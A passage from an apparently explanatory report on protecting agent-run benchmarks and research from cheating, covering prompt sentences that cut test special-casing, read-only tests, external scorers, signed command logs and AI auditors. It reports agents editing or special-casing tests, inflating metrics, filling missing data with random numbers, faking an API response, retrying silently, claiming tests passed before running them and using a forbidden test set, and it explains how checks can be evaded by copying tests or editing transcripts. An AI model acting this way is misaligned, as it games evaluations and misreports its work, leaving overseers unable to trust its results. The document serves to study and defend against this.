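Those models are old, but Ghosh found a similar effect with Sonnet 5.5. It cheated on 22 of 60 contradictory tasks under the standard prompt. Adding "This session is recorded." reduced this to 6, and adding "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." reduced it to 1. The model passed 28 or 29 of 30 ordinary tasks with or without an added sentence, which rules out only a large loss of performance. All the tasks were short, single-function problems, so the effect could be weaker in a long evaluation.

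### Shortcuts that look helpful

An agent can damage an evaluation while trying to be efficient. Zimmer and colleagues describe an agent that changed the number of evaluation samples to "speed up evaluation". The change happened to improve the metrics and gave the agent's method an unfair advantage over competing methods. The researchers responded with a rule against changing metrics, test sets or fixed settings. They don't report how large the advantage was or how often agents do this.

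A smaller random sample makes a score noisier but is as likely to raise it as to lower it. But an agent that restores the full sample only when the result looks bad will inflate the score. Zimmer and colleagues allow small runs for catching bugs and forbid agents to draw conclusions from them. The same rule works for benchmarks if the agent keeps trial runs out of the reported results.

If the agent patches the scorer after 90 of the run's 200 items have finished, the final percentage combines grades from two scorers. The agent should let the original scorer grade all 200 items, then apply the patched copy to all 200 saved answers.

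When data is missing, an agent may invent a replacement. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) reports that some earth science agents responded to a failed download by filling variables with random numbers and naming them as if they were the output of a scientific model. The developers now ban such substitutes and require a tool that can't reach its source to return an explicit failure that names what is missing.

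In one of Yang and colleagues' impossible tasks, a Qwen agent had no key for the AI service it was supposed to call. It wrote a fake response with plausible usage statistics and analysed that. In a benchmark run, the same behaviour would produce scores for a model that nobody had tested.

Retrying failed items without reporting it is probably the shortcut that looks most innocent. If the agent in the worked case reran the 70 failed items and the model had a 10% chance of passing each one the second time, the model would gain seven passes on average, or 3.5 points.

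An agent may retry after a crash if the plan allows retries and the agent logs them, but it first has to find out what caused the crash. Zimmer and colleagues tell agents to treat a crash as a bug, fix it and run the experiment again. This is good advice for developing a method, but in a benchmark run the model under test may have caused the crash, for example because its program used too much memory. In that case the crash should count as a failure.

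### What the safeguards cost and miss

Instructions don't stop every agent, so the engineer should also restrict what the agent can change. The easiest restriction is to make the test files read-only. Zhong and colleagues found this particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Read-only tests did not stop models from writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the models solved fewer of the original, fair tasks. An agent that runs an evaluation can also get around read-only files by copying the tests, editing the copy and reporting the score from that. Read-only files therefore have to be combined with a trusted scorer.

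One protection is to run the scorer outside the agent's workspace. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks for agents, grades from a location the agent can't reach, using the original script and data. Atinafu and Cohen found that this kind of protection lengthened typical runs by a quarter or more, but when they tested their full set of protections with a control agent that edited nothing, the increase was about 2%. They attribute most of the difference to active agents triggering more evaluations.

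An external scorer can still be faulty, and an agent can still exploit its rules. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), which tests agents on computer design, keeps its grading simulator out of the agent's reach but acknowledges that some shortcuts remain possible. It relies on records of the agent's actions to detect them.

The agent shouldn't be able to edit those records. In Ghosh's set-up, a program outside the agent's container signs a record of every command, and any later change makes the signature check fail. These records revealed the three temporary test edits, as well as five runs in which the agent wrote a report claiming that the tests had passed when it hadn't yet run them.

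Ghosh also scripted an agent to delete two incriminating commands from an ordinary transcript. The deletion fooled a simple checker that read the transcript, but the signed record kept both commands. Sonnet 5.5 never altered its transcript in 40 runs, so such tampering may be rare at present.

Someone has to run the signing program and keep its key secret, and outsiders have to trust that person. The record also needs a capable reader. Fixed rules applied to it caught only 27 of the 55 cheats in Ghosh's main experiment, whereas a language model that read the full record caught all 55. The model also caught all 55 when it read only the final reports, because the agents had confessed in them.

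Another option is to have someone else recompute the score. In *Scientist World* (2026), a separate agent reruns the finished model and the scoring, but is not allowed to retrain the model or change the method. It can reuse saved results, which saves computing time but makes the check less independent. In the 200-item case, a second party with the saved answers and the original scorer should get 130 passes. This check would expose an invented score or a patched scorer, but it would reproduce the eight faulty grades and would miss silent retries if the agent had saved only the later answers.

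### Auditing an agent's records

Reading the trajectory can reveal the retries, but a long run produces more text than most people will read. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues tested whether an AI auditor can help. Their research agent, described in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), saves its state after every query and keeps its code under version control.

In their first experiment, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from the system's report on a project to classify stars, and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. Some alterations changed a number or a sample size, while others removed a caveat or invented a validation step. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. An auditor based on GPT-5.6 Sol had to identify the altered claims.

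| Auditor's access | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Report and full records | 0.965 |
| Report only | 0.268 |

The auditor was less accurate with the records of two other research agents, mainly because the evidence was harder to find. In one of those records, all three auditors missed that a report no longer included a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence was scattered across separate experiments. An agent can make this kind of miss less likely by keeping all the entries about a fault together, as in the log above.

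The system's own developers reported these results, and their test was in one respect easier than a real audit because half the claims were false. In a mostly accurate report, a larger share of the auditor's alarms would be false. The experiment also measured only whether the report matched the records, and every claim in a report based on a faulty benchmark could pass that check.

In the second experiment, Queen and colleagues inserted 36 errors into a research paper written by an agent and gave eight people an hour each to find problems. Four people, chosen at random, had the paper and the code. The other four also had the saved records and an AI auditor they could question.

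| Group | Problems reported per person | Inserted errors found per person |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and code | 5.25 | 0.25 |
| Paper, code, records and AI auditor | 8.25 | 3.50 |

The difference is large, but each group had only four people. The first group was also forbidden to use any AI tools, so some or all of the difference may come from having an AI assistant rather than from the saved records. Even in the better group, each person found only about a tenth of the inserted errors on average. An hour with an AI auditor is a useful check, but far from enough to certify a report.

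An auditor needs restrictions too. Queen and colleagues gave theirs no tools for writing or editing files, but it could run shell commands, which can normally change files. Making the records read-only is safer. Queen and colleagues don't give a separate cost for an audit, though they acknowledge that the whole system is expensive.

Audits are more useful if they happen before the work is finished. When Siow and colleagues gave agents feedback during a run, more than a third of the violations disappeared. Queen and colleagues' agent was developing a model to predict the effects of protein mutations when an audit traced some of its data to a download of the held-out test set, which the agent had been told to avoid. The audit also identified the round in which this happened. The researchers went back to the state saved at the end of the fifth round, blocked the source and repeated the later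 rounds, so they lost only part of the work.
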